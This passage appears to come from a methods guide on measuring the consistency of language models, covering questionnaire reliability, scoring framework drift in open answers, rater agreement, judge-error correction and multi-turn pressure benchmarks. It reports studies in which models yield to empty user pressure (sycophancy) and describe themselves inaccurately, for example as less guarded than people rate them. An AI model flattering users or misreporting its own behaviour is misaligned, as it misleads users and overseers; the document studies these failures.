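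| Contreras | Correlation between the models' scores | at least 0.965 | –0.067 on average (statements to scenarios) |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested six models at two levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.4's scores changed the most between the two levels, even though it had one of the highest intraclass correlations in the audit. Splitting the questionnaire into 12 separate requests also changed the scores, with a standardised shift of up to 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each request repeated the employee's profile, but the model could no longer see its answers to the other parts.

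In Contreras's study, the correlation between a model's answers to statements about a tendency and its answers to scenarios about the same tendency was about zero. Some loss of agreement was likely, because the scenarios may measure something slightly different and there were only five per tendency, compared with 20 statements. Even so, a correlation this low is hard to reconcile with the idea that both formats measure one stable trait.

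### How the intraclass correlation works

PERSIST reports variation in points on the answer scale, while the audit compares variation between repeats with differences between respondents. The intraclass correlation is:

variance between respondents ÷ (variance between respondents + variance between repeats)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The table below shows invented scale scores for three models. Each model plays three simulated employees and answers twice as each one.

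| Model | Employee 1 | Employee 2 | Employee 3 | Gap between repeats | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0, 2.2 | 3.2, 3.0 | 4.0, 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Q | 2.9, 3.1 | 3.3, 3.1 | 3.3, 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| R | 1.8, 2.4 | 3.4, 2.8 | 3.8, 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

For model P, the employees' average scores are 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1, which have a variance of 1.00. Two scores that differ by 0.2 have a variance of 0.02. Averaging two scores halves this repeat variance, so the evaluator subtracts 0.01 from 1.00 to get the true variance between employees. The intraclass correlation is then 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.02), or 0.98.

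Model Q's repeats differ by the same amount as P's, but its employees' averages are much closer together, at 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, so its intraclass correlation is only 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.02), or 0.60. Model R's repeats differ by three times as much as Q's, yet R scores higher because its employees' averages are far apart. Of the two, only R would pass the cut-off of 0.70 that psychologists often use.

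Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results suggest that this matters in practice. When they changed only the role in a profile, from manager to non-manager or the reverse, scores moved by between 0.18 and 0.98 of the standard deviation among real employees, depending on the model. A model whose scores change more with the profile spreads its simulated employees further apart, so it will get a higher intraclass correlation than a model whose scores change less, even if their repeats vary by the same amount.

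A chat model that answers as itself has no set of respondents, but an evaluator can still calculate an intraclass correlation across questions or across several models. The result then depends on how different those questions or models are. Contreras's correlations came from 25 models by 17 developers. They would have been much lower if the 25 had been nearly identical versions of one model with the same variation between runs.

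### Single answers and averages

PERSIST measured variation in answers to single items, while the reliability figures are for scores that combine many answers. Each of Contreras's scales has 10 to 29 items, so a model's score from 15 runs is an average of 150 to 435 answers.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) report figures for both single answers and averages in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, with one item per request, at a temperature of 1.0. Three items happened to appear twice in the same questionnaire with identical prompts. The models gave exactly the same answer in 98 of the 139 valid pairs (70.5%).

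Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers to these items once for each appearance, and the two averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models.

The two figures come from different items and measure agreement in different ways. Exact matching is strict and counts a change from 4 to 5 as no better than a change from 1 to 5. The correlation for the three repeated items, 0.550, is a fairer comparison with 0.915, though three items are very few. An evaluator would expect the gap between these correlations if single answers vary and much of the variation cancels out in an average.

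If items vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is the standard deviation of one item divided by the square root of the number of items. Suppose a model's answer to each item has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in PERSIST. The average of ten items will then have a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the standard deviation of scores across the simulated employees is 0.35, the intraclass correlation will be 0.93, the same as GPT-5.4's. The same model could therefore show both the instability found in PERSIST and the reliability found in the audit.

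Averaging does not remove a shift that affects many items in the same direction. If a new set of instructions raises every answer by a quarter of a point, the average rises by the same amount, no matter how many items the scale has. This is why a score can be almost perfectly repeatable in one format and change completely in another.

A stable average can also hide unstable answers, as the totals in the organ example could, so it is of limited use to someone who asks a single question.

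### Whether a stable score predicts behaviour

A model's description of itself in a questionnaire can be stable but inaccurate. To check these descriptions, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations that gave the model a chance to be opinionated. Each of the 25 models answered every request five times, producing 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five traits that the questionnaire measured, and three judge models rated all 2,500.

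The models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval –0.07 to 0.18). The human raters and the judge models agreed with each other much better, at 0.51, so the replies contained differences that raters could detect.

The results are clearest for guardedness, a model's tendency to be cautious and refuse requests. People's ratings were most reliable on this trait, yet their correlation with the questionnaire results was –0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

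Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but its confidence interval ran from –0.18 to 0.70. How verbose models said they were also correlated only weakly with how many words they wrote (0.12).

These correlations are approximate. The human ratings were noisy enough that even a perfect questionnaire would have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The study covered just 25 models, so a moderate link could still exist for verbosity, boldness or responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user). The evidence that the questionnaire as a whole is a poor guide to behaviour is much stronger, especially since Contreras registered the main plan before collecting the data.

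Checking a questionnaire only against judge models' ratings could hide weak agreement with people's ratings. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Contreras did not correct for testing several traits and calls the pattern suggestive.

Plisiecki and colleagues offer a possible reason why a stable score might not measure the trait it is named after. A single underlying pattern accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models across their 45 questionnaires. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it favoured socially desirable answers. Two models could therefore get consistently different empathy scores mainly because one more readily claims to have feelings.

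When a model plays someone else, its answers can also be repeatable but inaccurate. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the four most repeatable models, but its simulated employees resembled the real survey data less than any other model's did.

*Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar gap within long conversations. It assigned models personas of different intensity and measured them with both the model's own questionnaire answers and observers' ratings of the conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of the most intense personas rose by an average of 0.20 points. The observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points over the same turns, depending on how the prompt described the persona, so an evaluator who relied on the questionnaire would have missed the decline.

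## Judging whether an answer keeps its framework

Questionnaire answers are numbers, so an evaluator can compare two by subtracting. Open answers are harder to compare because two replies can express the same principle in different words, or different principles in nearly the same words. Researchers have tried at least four ways of scoring open answers: comparing the text, labelling each step of the reasoning, comparing sequences of values, and translating the answers into logic.

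An invented pair of answers shows how much the choice matters. The question comes from the organ test, and in it patient A is both sicker than patient B and likely to gain more years of life. A model answers in two fresh chats:

- **Answer 1:** "Patient A is sicker. She could die within weeks. She would also gain more years. Her urgency decides it, so A should receive the liver."
- **Answer 2:** "Patient A is sicker. She would also gain more years. A liver should do the most good. Her benefit decides it, so A should receive the liver."

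Both answers pick patient A and mention need and benefit. However, the deciding reason is need in answer 1 and benefit in answer 2, even though the model received no new fact in between. A good scoring method should report this change as drift.

### Comparing the text

The two answers share 18 of their 27 distinct words, which gives a word overlap of 0.67. Two other methods are meant to capture more of the meaning. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. An *entailment classifier* is a small language model that takes two texts and classifies the second as following from the first (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral).

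In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, Prestes (2026) tried all three methods on 21 questions that ask a model about itself, including its identity, memory and consciousness. Five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters answered each question ten times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 3,150 answers, each in a fresh chat. Ten people then rated 80 pairs of answers from 1 (strongly inconsistent) to 5 (fully consistent), ignoring accuracy and writing quality.

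Word overlap and embeddings had almost no correlation with the average human rating (rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.08). The classifier's scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.80 for entailment and –0.71 for contradiction. Prestes deliberately included some clearly consistent and some clearly inconsistent pairs, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in a random sample, yet word overlap and embeddings still did poorly. They probably did so because similarity measures can place conflicting statements close together when they are about the same subject, such as "I am only a program" and "I am self-aware".

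The methods can also give opposite results on whether a model has become more stable. When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the average embedding similarity of StableLM Zephyr's answers fell from 0.85 to 0.69, but the share of its answer pairs without a contradiction rose from 0.84 to 0.92. Unrelated answers don't contradict each other, so a model's score on the second measure can improve when more of its answers are off the subject.

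A model can also change its framework without contradicting itself. The two organ answers reach the same verdict, and Patient A can be both sicker and more likely to benefit, so a classifier would probably label the answers neutral. An evaluator who counted contradictions would then record no drift.

### Similar format and similar meaning

Layout also affects measures of similarity. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether models' repeated answers became more alike when the models were told to sort the information in a problem into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before making a decision. Twelve recent models answered eight dilemmas from student life, written in Korean, ten times each under four sets of instructions. Some instructions required JSON, a data format that labels every item, for example as "fact"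 or "action".

Lee and Park scored similarity by how close each answer's embedding was to the average embedding of its group of ten:

| Instructions | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Answer freely | 0.960 |
| Use JSON | 0.977 |
| Sort the information | 0.981 |
| Sort the information and use JSON | 0.985 |

JSON alone seemed to make the models much more consistent, with an effect size of 1.88 standard deviations. Lee and Park then removed the labels and punctuation from the answers and calculated the similarities again. The effect of JSON fell to –0.20, which was not statistically significant, while the effect of sorting fell only from 2.64 to 2.24. The answers in JSON had looked alike because they all contained the same labels.

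For example, if both organ answers included the labels "facts", "principle", "reason" and "verdict", they would share 22 of 31 distinct words instead of 18 of 27. Their overlap would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 with no change in the reasoning.

Lee and Park also ran a sham control, which imitates the structure of a treatment but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. They attribute about 45% of the improvement in similarity to structure and about 55% to the sorting into facts, assumptions and emotions. Only the full method both raised similarity and made models less likely to change their decision on a second turn. The share attributed to structure is surprising, since JSON had no effect once the labels were gone. Perhaps a demanding structure narrows what a model writes in a way that a plain set of labels does not.

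These gains are large in standard deviations mainly because the models differed so little. The free answers already scored 0.960, and sorting added only 0.021. One of the researchers has filed patent applications on the method, so an independent replication would be useful. Removing the labels solves the format problem, but the remaining score still comes from embeddings, which barely tracked human judgments of consistency in Prestes's study.

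### Labelling each step of the reasoning

Another approach is to label the principles themselves. For *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, researchers gave 1,200 moral scenarios to GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompt asked for four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. A judge model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories:

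- **Kantian deontology** judges an action by moral duties, whatever its consequences.
- **Act utilitarianism** judges it by the total good and harm it causes.
- **Virtue ethics** asks what a person of good character would do.
- **Contractualism** asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the action.
- **Contractarianism** asks which rules self-interested people would agree to.

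The theory with the most points is the step's dominant framework. The *framework drift rate* is the share of step-to-step transitions, three in a four-step answer, in which the dominant framework changes. It averaged between 55.4% and 57.7%, depending on the model. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept one dominant framework throughout.

These switches happen within a single answer, so they are not drift in the sense of a change of framework from one answer to the next. A model that went from duty to consequences and back in the same way in every chat would have a high drift rate even though its reasoning was stable. In the organ example, with N for a step about need and B for a step about benefit, answer 1 is NNBN and answer 2 is NBBB. Answer 1 switches at two of the three transitions between steps, and answer 2 switches at one. The rates don't reflect that answer 1 relies mostly on need and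 answer 2 mostly on benefit.

Switching frameworks is not necessarily a fault, either. The third step of the prompt called for multiple perspectives, and all three models leaned towards utilitarian reasoning there. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction may have encouraged this. In a separate experiment, when they told six OpenAI models to use a single theory throughout the structured steps, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4%.

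The dominant framework's lead may also have been small. For each model and step, the highest-scoring theory received an average of 23.5 to 28.7 points, where an equal split would give each theory 20, though individual steps may have had larger leads than these averages suggest. If two theories are nearly tied, a difference of a few points in the judge's scoring will register as a switch.

Three trained annotators checked a sample of the judge's scores. The average cosine similarity between their points and the judge's was 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. When points are spread widely across the theories, the similarity can be this high even if the annotator and the judge disagree about which theory is dominant. For example, if a person gives the five theories 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 points and the judge gives them 15, 20, 20, 15 and 30, the similarity is 0.90. The check is therefore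 weak evidence that people and the judge would have counted the same switches.

Human annotators' ratings and the judge's scores also seem to conflict on whether the switches made sense. Annotators called a switch logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. The judge scored the same property from 0 to 1, and its averages for the three models were between 0.185 and 0.191. Answers with no switches automatically received a 1, so answers with switches must have averaged about 0.03 or less. The human sample was small, but the disagreement is a serious problem for measuring drift, because a justified change of framework isn't drift.

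### When a judge and a measure follow the same rule

The same researchers combined their results into a single consistency score for each answer. It is the average of three quantities:

- the share of steps that have the answer's most common dominant framework
- one minus the framework drift rate
- one minus a measure of how evenly the points are spread over the five theories

As a test of the consistency score, the judge model rated the coherence of 113 answers from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.961 with the score.

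The researchers say that this correlation is not independent validation. They had given the judge the framework label for every step and told it to score an answer 80 to 100 if it kept one framework and 20 to 50 if it switched. The consistency score follows nearly the same rule, so the judge's scores were bound to agree with it. The correlation shows that the judge applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule captures what a reader would call coherent reasoning.

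Human raters who did not see the labels provided a more independent test, and the measure failed it. They gave almost identical average ratings to the three categories of answer the researchers compared (81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 out of 100), whereas the judge's ratings differed between categories. The researchers suggest that readers may not notice a change of framework, or that a single rating for overall coherence may be too crude to detect one, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

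An evaluator can avoid this kind of circularity by asking people whether two answers rest on the same principle, without showing them the judge's labels or the scoring rule. Prestes's check came closer to this because the raters judged consistency from the answers alone, and the entailment classifier had learned its categories from a separate collection of texts.

### Comparing sequences of values

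The step labels become more useful when the evaluator compares them between answers. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DRIFTLENS* to find out whether personal details in a chatbot's memory change how it reasons. A labelling model gave each step of an answer a symbol for the value behind it. The symbols covered 11 narrow categories, grouped into four broad ones: social (how people treat each other), practical (getting a task done), protective (preventing harm) and personal (inner experience). The researchers then compared the sequences of symbols for the same question asked with and without personal details.

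The two distance measures both run from 0, for identical sequences, to 1. *Dynamic time warping* lines up the two sequences in order and allows one symbol to match several neighbouring symbols in the other sequence. It finds the alignment with the fewest mismatches and divides the number of mismatches by the length of the longer sequence. For NNBN and NBBB, the first two N's of NNBN can match the single N of NBBB, and the B of NNBN can match the first two B's of NBBB. Only the final N and the final B don't match, so the distance is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

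The other measure, which Fang and colleagues call *SRI*, is the average of two parts. One part is the *edit distance*, meaning the smallest number of symbols that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, again divided by the longer length. Turning NNBN into NBBB takes two replacements, so this part is 0.50. The other part ignores order and compares how often each symbol appears, using the formula:

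√[½ × Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)]

Here p and q are a symbol's shares in the two sequences, m is the average of p and q, and Σ means the sum over all symbols. N makes up three-quarters of answer 1 and one-quarter of answer 2, and the shares are reversed for B, so m is one-half for both symbols. Each sum comes to 0.189, and the square root is 0.43. SRI is (0.50 + 0.43) ÷ 2, or 0.47.

The two measures can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose the model gives another answer in a third chat:

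- **Answer 3:** "Patient A would gain more years. She is also sicker. She could die within weeks. Her urgency decides it, so A should receive the liver."

This answer, BNNN, makes the same points as answer 1 in a different order and rests on the same principle. But its time-warping distance from answer 1 is 0.50, twice the distance between answers 1 and 2. SRI ranks the two kinds of change correctly, at 0.25 for the reordered answer and 0.47 for the one with a new framework. Fang and colleagues chose time warping because it picks up reordering, so this sensitivity isn't a flaw in their study, but it makes time warping a poor choice for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the principle changed.

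The symbols also have to suit the subject. A labeller using the four broad DRIFTLENS categories could reasonably mark both "she could die within weeks" and "she would gain more years" as protective. Both distances would then shrink or fall to zero.

To make their labels more reliable, Fang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the definitions over 78 rounds, wherever three labelling models disagreed. Agreement between the labelling models rose from less than 50% to more than 83% on average. When one model labelled identical answers twice, more than 80% of the labels matched. Up to a fifth of the labels could therefore change even when the answer has not, so a distance above 0 is not enough to show drift.

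Fang and colleagues first measured a baseline, the distance between answers when nothing had been added to the question. They then tested two kinds of addition with predictable effects. Meaningless text, such as filler words or extra spaces, should make little difference. It raised the time-warping distance by 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0% for Qwen3-4B, neither statistically significant. A major life event, such as a bereavement or a lost job, should make a large difference, and it raised the distance by 77.8% and 23.2%, respectively.

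Against this baseline, personal details such as age, occupation and disability changed the reasoning of all four models in the main test, with effects on SRI ranging from 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues can treat these changes as unwanted because people had checked that the details were irrelevant to the questions. The distance alone cannot distinguish drift from a warranted update. For example, someone who has just lost a job may need different advice about money, and a model that took this into account would get a high score for drift.

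### Translating answers into logic

A stricter method is to turn each answer into formal statements and look for conflicts between them. Nokhiz and colleagues, who tested whether models reason consistently within a single school of ethics, used *modal logic*, which adds symbols for "necessarily", "possibly" and "obligatory" to ordinary logic. Software agents running on Google's Gemini translated the answers into this logic with help from human annotators.

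The study tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on four scenarios:

- lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death
- dividing a library budget between busy and small branches
- choosing between a children's palliative care wing and a screening clinic
- dismissing a remorseful employee

For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts reflecting each of three theories (duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics), without naming the theory. Each model answered each prompt once. Three answers make only three pairs, a very small sample, and the whole study had 108.

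The headline contradiction rate of 78% comes from one scenario and one school of ethics. In the dementia scenario with duty-based prompts, the researchers found conflicts in seven of nine pairs, with two of three each for GPT-OSS and Mistral and all three for Llama. Adding up the published results for every combination gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Duty-based ethics had nine of those conflicts, utilitarianism seven and virtue ethics three, in 36 pairs each.

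#### Whether the prompts are morally equivalent

The prompts differ in more than framing, although the abstract describes the scenarios as morally equivalent with only the framing changed. In the dementia scenario, one prompt presents lying to the mother as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth. Another presents telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The question in each is whether the act is morally correct. Since the acts are opposites, "no" to one and "yes" to the other could express a single consistent view. The prompts also contain arguments for opposite sides, and a model might reasonably respond to a good argument.

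The utilitarian prompts about the library supply different facts. In one, small rural branches serve people with no alternatives, so funding them would bring a massive gain in benefit. In another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A perfect utilitarian should answer these prompts differently, so at least some of the conflicts may be warranted updates.

Random variation is another possible cause. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show how often a model's answers to the same prompt would have conflicted.

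#### What counts as a conflict

Some of the conflicts are also much weaker than contradictions. In the paper's example from the dementia scenario, the morality of the choice depends on motivations and consequences in one of Llama's answers. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term consequences. The researchers call this an inconsistency because the two statements "do not completely align". Most readers would probably see them as two versions of the same cautious position.

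The organ answers show how a translation can create a conflict like this one. Suppose the translator reads answer 1 as "if A is more urgent, A should get the liver" and answer 2 as "if A would benefit more, A should get the liver". Both statements can be true, so there is no conflict. But if the translator reads "decides it" as "if and only if", the two statements together imply that A is more urgent exactly when A would benefit more. Neither answer claims that, and it is false of patients in general, so the evaluator would record an inconsistency. The result depends on the translator's choice between "if" and "if and only if", which the model's answers don't specify.

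A lack of conflict doesn't show that an answer kept to its framework, either. Given the duty-based prompt about lying, Llama appealed to compassion and consequences. If it had done so in all three answers, the logic might have found no conflicts, even though none of the answers followed the framework.

The table below shows how the methods score answers 1 and 2.

| Method | Result | Drift reported? |
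|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.67 | No |
| Entailment classifier | Probably neutral | No |
| Switches between steps | Two of three, and one of three | Does not compare the answers |
| Time-warping distance | 0.25 | Less than for a mere change of order |
| SRI | 0.47 | Yes, if the baseline is lower |
| Logic | Depends on the translation | Only with "if and only if" |

Most of these methods do badly because they weight every sentence equally, while the change of framework is in the sentence that gives the deciding reason. In a test on one subject, the evaluator can label that reason directly as "need first", "benefit first" or "mixed". She should tell labellers how to treat a reason that an answer mentions but doesn't rely on. Otherwise, one labeller will mark both organ answers as "mixed" and report perfect stability, while another will report drift.

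### Disagreement between human raters

Even trained raters can disagree about moral reasoning. *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (Kim, 2026) describes a study of how models respond to conflicts between values, such as privacy and the prevention of harm. Three trained raters judged whether each of 1,500 answers showed "interpretative collapse", meaning it had stopped engaging with both sides of the conflict. Any two raters agreed on about 57% of the answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.04 to 0.05.

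Kappa is low because two raters who never read the answers would also agree much of the time. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement – chance agreement) ÷ (1 – chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 34% of answers as collapsed and 66% as not collapsed, at random. They will both choose "collapsed" for 0.34 × 0.34 of the answers, or 11.6%, and both choose "not collapsed" for 0.66 × 0.66, or 43.6%, so they will agree by chance on about 55%. The 34% is invented, but Kim's figures do imply chance agreement of about 55%. With observed agreement of 57%, kappa is (0.57 – 0.55) ÷ (1 – 0.55), or about 0.04. Out of 1,500 answers, two raters agreed on about 855, when guessing would have produced about 825 agreements.

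By comparison, the direct and nondirect labels in the RAND-led suicide study reached a kappa of 0.89. It is much easier to judge whether an answer gives specific information than whether it has stopped taking a moral conflict seriously. Labels such as "need first" are probably between the two in difficulty.

Using more raters helps if they have at least a roughly similar idea of what they are judging. In Prestes's study, the intraclass correlation was 0.56 for a single rater and 0.93 for the average of all ten. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is:

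reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n – 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. With r at 0.564 and n at 10, the result is 0.93. Kappa is similar enough to an intraclass correlation to use as r for a rough comparison. With r at 0.045, it would take about 190 raters to reach 0.90, so it makes more sense to rewrite the instructions than to add raters.

Kim points out that the raters' disagreement could come from real differences in moral outlook, ambiguous answers, different thresholds for "collapse" or ordinary mistakes. The study settled disagreements by majority vote and adjudication, and Kim published the low agreement figures with the data. The curves relating collapse to randomness in the models' output had adjusted R² values of 0.93 to 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit), but Kim acknowledges that a good fit doesn't show what the raters were measuring.

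Kappa can also be low for raters who agree on most answers if one label is rare, which is likely in a test of a stable model. Suppose two raters each mark six of 200 answers as drift, but only one answer is marked by both. They agree on 190 answers, or 95%. Chance agreement is 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.14. The low kappa correctly reflects their disagreement about which answers drifted, but not their agreement that drift was rare. An evaluator should report the raw agreement, kappa and the number of times each rater used each label.

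### Correcting for errors by the judge

Judge models make mistakes, and even a small error rate can make a stable model look unstable. Suppose a model keeps the same framework in every answer, but the judge wrongly marks 5% of its answers as drift. If each question is asked ten times and the errors are independent, all ten answers will pass only about 60% of the time. A model that really drifted in 5% of its answers would get the same result from a judge that made no mistakes. On a test of 12 questions, the stable model would pass about seven on average.

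The judge's errors may not be independent. If the judge always misreads a phrase that the model tends to use for one question, that question will fail nearly every time while the others pass. This would look like drift on that question, and more repeats would make the false result seem more certain.

An evaluator can correct the overall drift rate if she knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of steady answers that the judge marks as drift, and the *miss rate* is the share of drifted answers that it marks as steady. The judge's observed drift rate includes the real drift that it catches and the steady answers that it gets wrong:

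observed rate = true rate × (1 – miss rate) + (1 – true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate – false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 – false-alarm rate – miss rate)

Suppose the judge marks 12% of answers as drift, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or about 9.3%. If the judge had marked 5% as drift, the corrected rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce that rate. An observed rate below 5% gives a negative result, which the evaluator should treat as zero.

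The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the evaluator estimated the false-alarm rate by checking 100 steady answers by hand and found that the judge had marked five of them as drift. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The corrected drift rate would be about 13% with a false-alarm rate of 2% and about 1% with a false-alarm rate of 11%, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model drifted often or hardly at all.

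The formula also corrects only the average and doesn't show which answers the judge got wrong. To find out whether a particular question really failed, a person has to read the answers the judge marked as drift. This removes false alarms but not misses, so that person should also read a random sample of the answers that passed.

All of this assumes that human labels can serve as the standard. If the people who check the judge agree with each other as little as Kim's raters did, the judge's false-alarm rate will depend on whose labels the evaluator uses, and the corrected drift rate will be precise but have no clear meaning.

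## Follow-up questions and pressure within one conversation

A chat model doesn't remember earlier turns, so the software sends it the whole transcript, including its own answers, with each new user message. If its first answer in a conversation about organ allocation favors "need first", that answer is part of the input at turn 2. Later answers may favor "need first" because the principle is already in the transcript. If random sampling had produced "benefit first" at turn 1, the model's answers might have kept favoring that for the rest of the chat.

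An evaluator cannot count five answers in one chat as five independent repeats, because later answers can depend on earlier ones. Ten chats of five turns yield 50 answers, but if the first answer in each chat determines the other four, those 50 answers provide only ten independent pieces of evidence. The evaluator therefore has to treat each conversation as the unit of analysis and run the script in many fresh chats.

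Follow-up questions can show something that fresh chats cannot, which is how much it takes to make a model change its answer.

### Counting changes of side

SYCON Bench (Hong and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a model keeps its position over five rounds of disagreement. The name comes from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's method. In the debate setting, the model receives a stance to defend, and the user repeats a general disagreement word for word in every round. Two other settings, on stereotypes and false assumptions, have their own fixed scripts. A judge model labels each reply as for, against or neutral toward the stance.

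The benchmark measures the *turn of flip*, which is the round in which the model first abandons its stance, and the *number of flips*, which is how many times it changes sides. The table below applies both measures to four invented chats in which the model starts from "need first".

| Chat | Replies to the five challenges | Turn of flip | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | need, need, need, need, need | none | 0 |
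| 2 | need, need, benefit, benefit, benefit | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | need, need, benefit, need, benefit | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | benefit, benefit, benefit, benefit, benefit | 1 | 1 |

Chat 2, where the model changed its answer once, has the same turn of flip as chat 3, where it went back and forth, and the same number of flips as chat 4, where it gave in immediately.

The average round at which a model flips can be misleading if it leaves out chats with no flip. If the model never flips in nine chats out of ten and flips at round 1 in the tenth, the average is 1, the worst possible result, even though the model is very steady. Reporting the share of chats in which the model still holds its original position after each round avoids this problem.

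### When changing the answer is right

Pulipaka and colleagues object that a flip count treats a warranted update as a failure. To show this, they ran GPT-5.6-Luna on 55 of their own scenarios in which the user supplies valid new evidence partway through. By SYCON's rules, Luna flipped in 25. Their own judge model passed 14 of those 25 because Luna had revised its position in response to the evidence. The judge failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the flip. It also failed nine of the 30 chats without a flip, and in those nine Luna had accommodated the user without changing sides.

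The objection applies to the measure more than to SYCON Bench itself. The benchmark's scripted user never offers a valid reason to change an answer, so a flip in its conversations is a fair sign of yielding, and Pulipaka and colleagues don't dispute that the benchmark measures persistence. But it can't distinguish sound judgement from stubbornness. Suppose an evaluator challenges each of two models 20 times with empty disagreement and 20 times with a decisive new fact. The sound model changes its answer once under empty disagreement and 19 times after the new fact. The stubborn model changes its answer once under empty disagreement and twice after the new fact. The two models tie on empty disagreement alone. If the evaluator counts all 40 challenges together, the stubborn model looks far more stable, with 3 flips to the sound model's 20.

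FIGS has separate rules for pressure and for new evidence. In its running example, a team lead says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that the missed deadline doesn't establish intent. If the team lead then says "I need you to take my side", the model should keep its position, because insistence, distress and status are not evidence. If the team lead instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotage, the model should change its position. Under a third rule, the model's first reply should not depend on what the user hopes to hear.

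In the organ test, a new fact often justifies changing the verdict but not the framework. A model that switches to patient B because the liver is incompatible with patient A can still reason from need, since B is now the sickest patient who can use the liver. Justifying a new framework usually takes an argument about which principle is better.

#### What the FIGS conversations found

FIGS uses a language model to play the user. This simulator has a plan for five messages, a personal background and a texting style, and it adapts to what the tested model writes. An adaptive user is more realistic than a script, but it means that two tested models don't face exactly the same pressure. Sycophancy failure rates changed by 3 to 5 points between reruns of the same scenarios.

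Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models on 390 sycophancy scenarios. The share of conversations containing a failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was yielding to empty pressure, which occurred in 33% of conversations on average. A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first reduced that average to 5%. Resistance to pressure therefore depends partly on the system prompt, and a result obtained under one prompt may not hold under another. The same prompt also made several models colder. On a separate set of 110 scenarios, the rate at which Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

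Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, but this is limited evidence that yielding builds up. Each conversation has five replies, so 80% of failures would come after the first even if they were spread evenly. The scenarios also add pressure as they go.

The evidence about warranted updates is much thinner. In 16 runs (eight models, each under two prompts), the judge never found that a model had failed to update when it should have. Current models may rarely make this mistake. But 21 of the 30 chats where Luna didn't flip passed the judge, and in most of those 21 its first answer was already right, so the new evidence didn't require a correction. FIGS therefore tests whether models yield too easily much more thoroughly than whether they are too stubborn.

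The distinction also matters for tests with a single challenge. In SycEval, an earlier benchmark, a model answers questions in mathematics and medicine and then receives a rebuttal. Any change in correctness counts as sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test on 400 questions, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, and the method flagged 40 replies as sycophantic. In nine of these, the model had corrected a wrong answer, and in another 11 it had kept a correct answer that the grader misjudged.

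### Counterarguments without open disagreement

A model can change its answer because of the argument an objection contains or because the objection signals that somebody is unhappy with the answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the argument, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 academic subjects.

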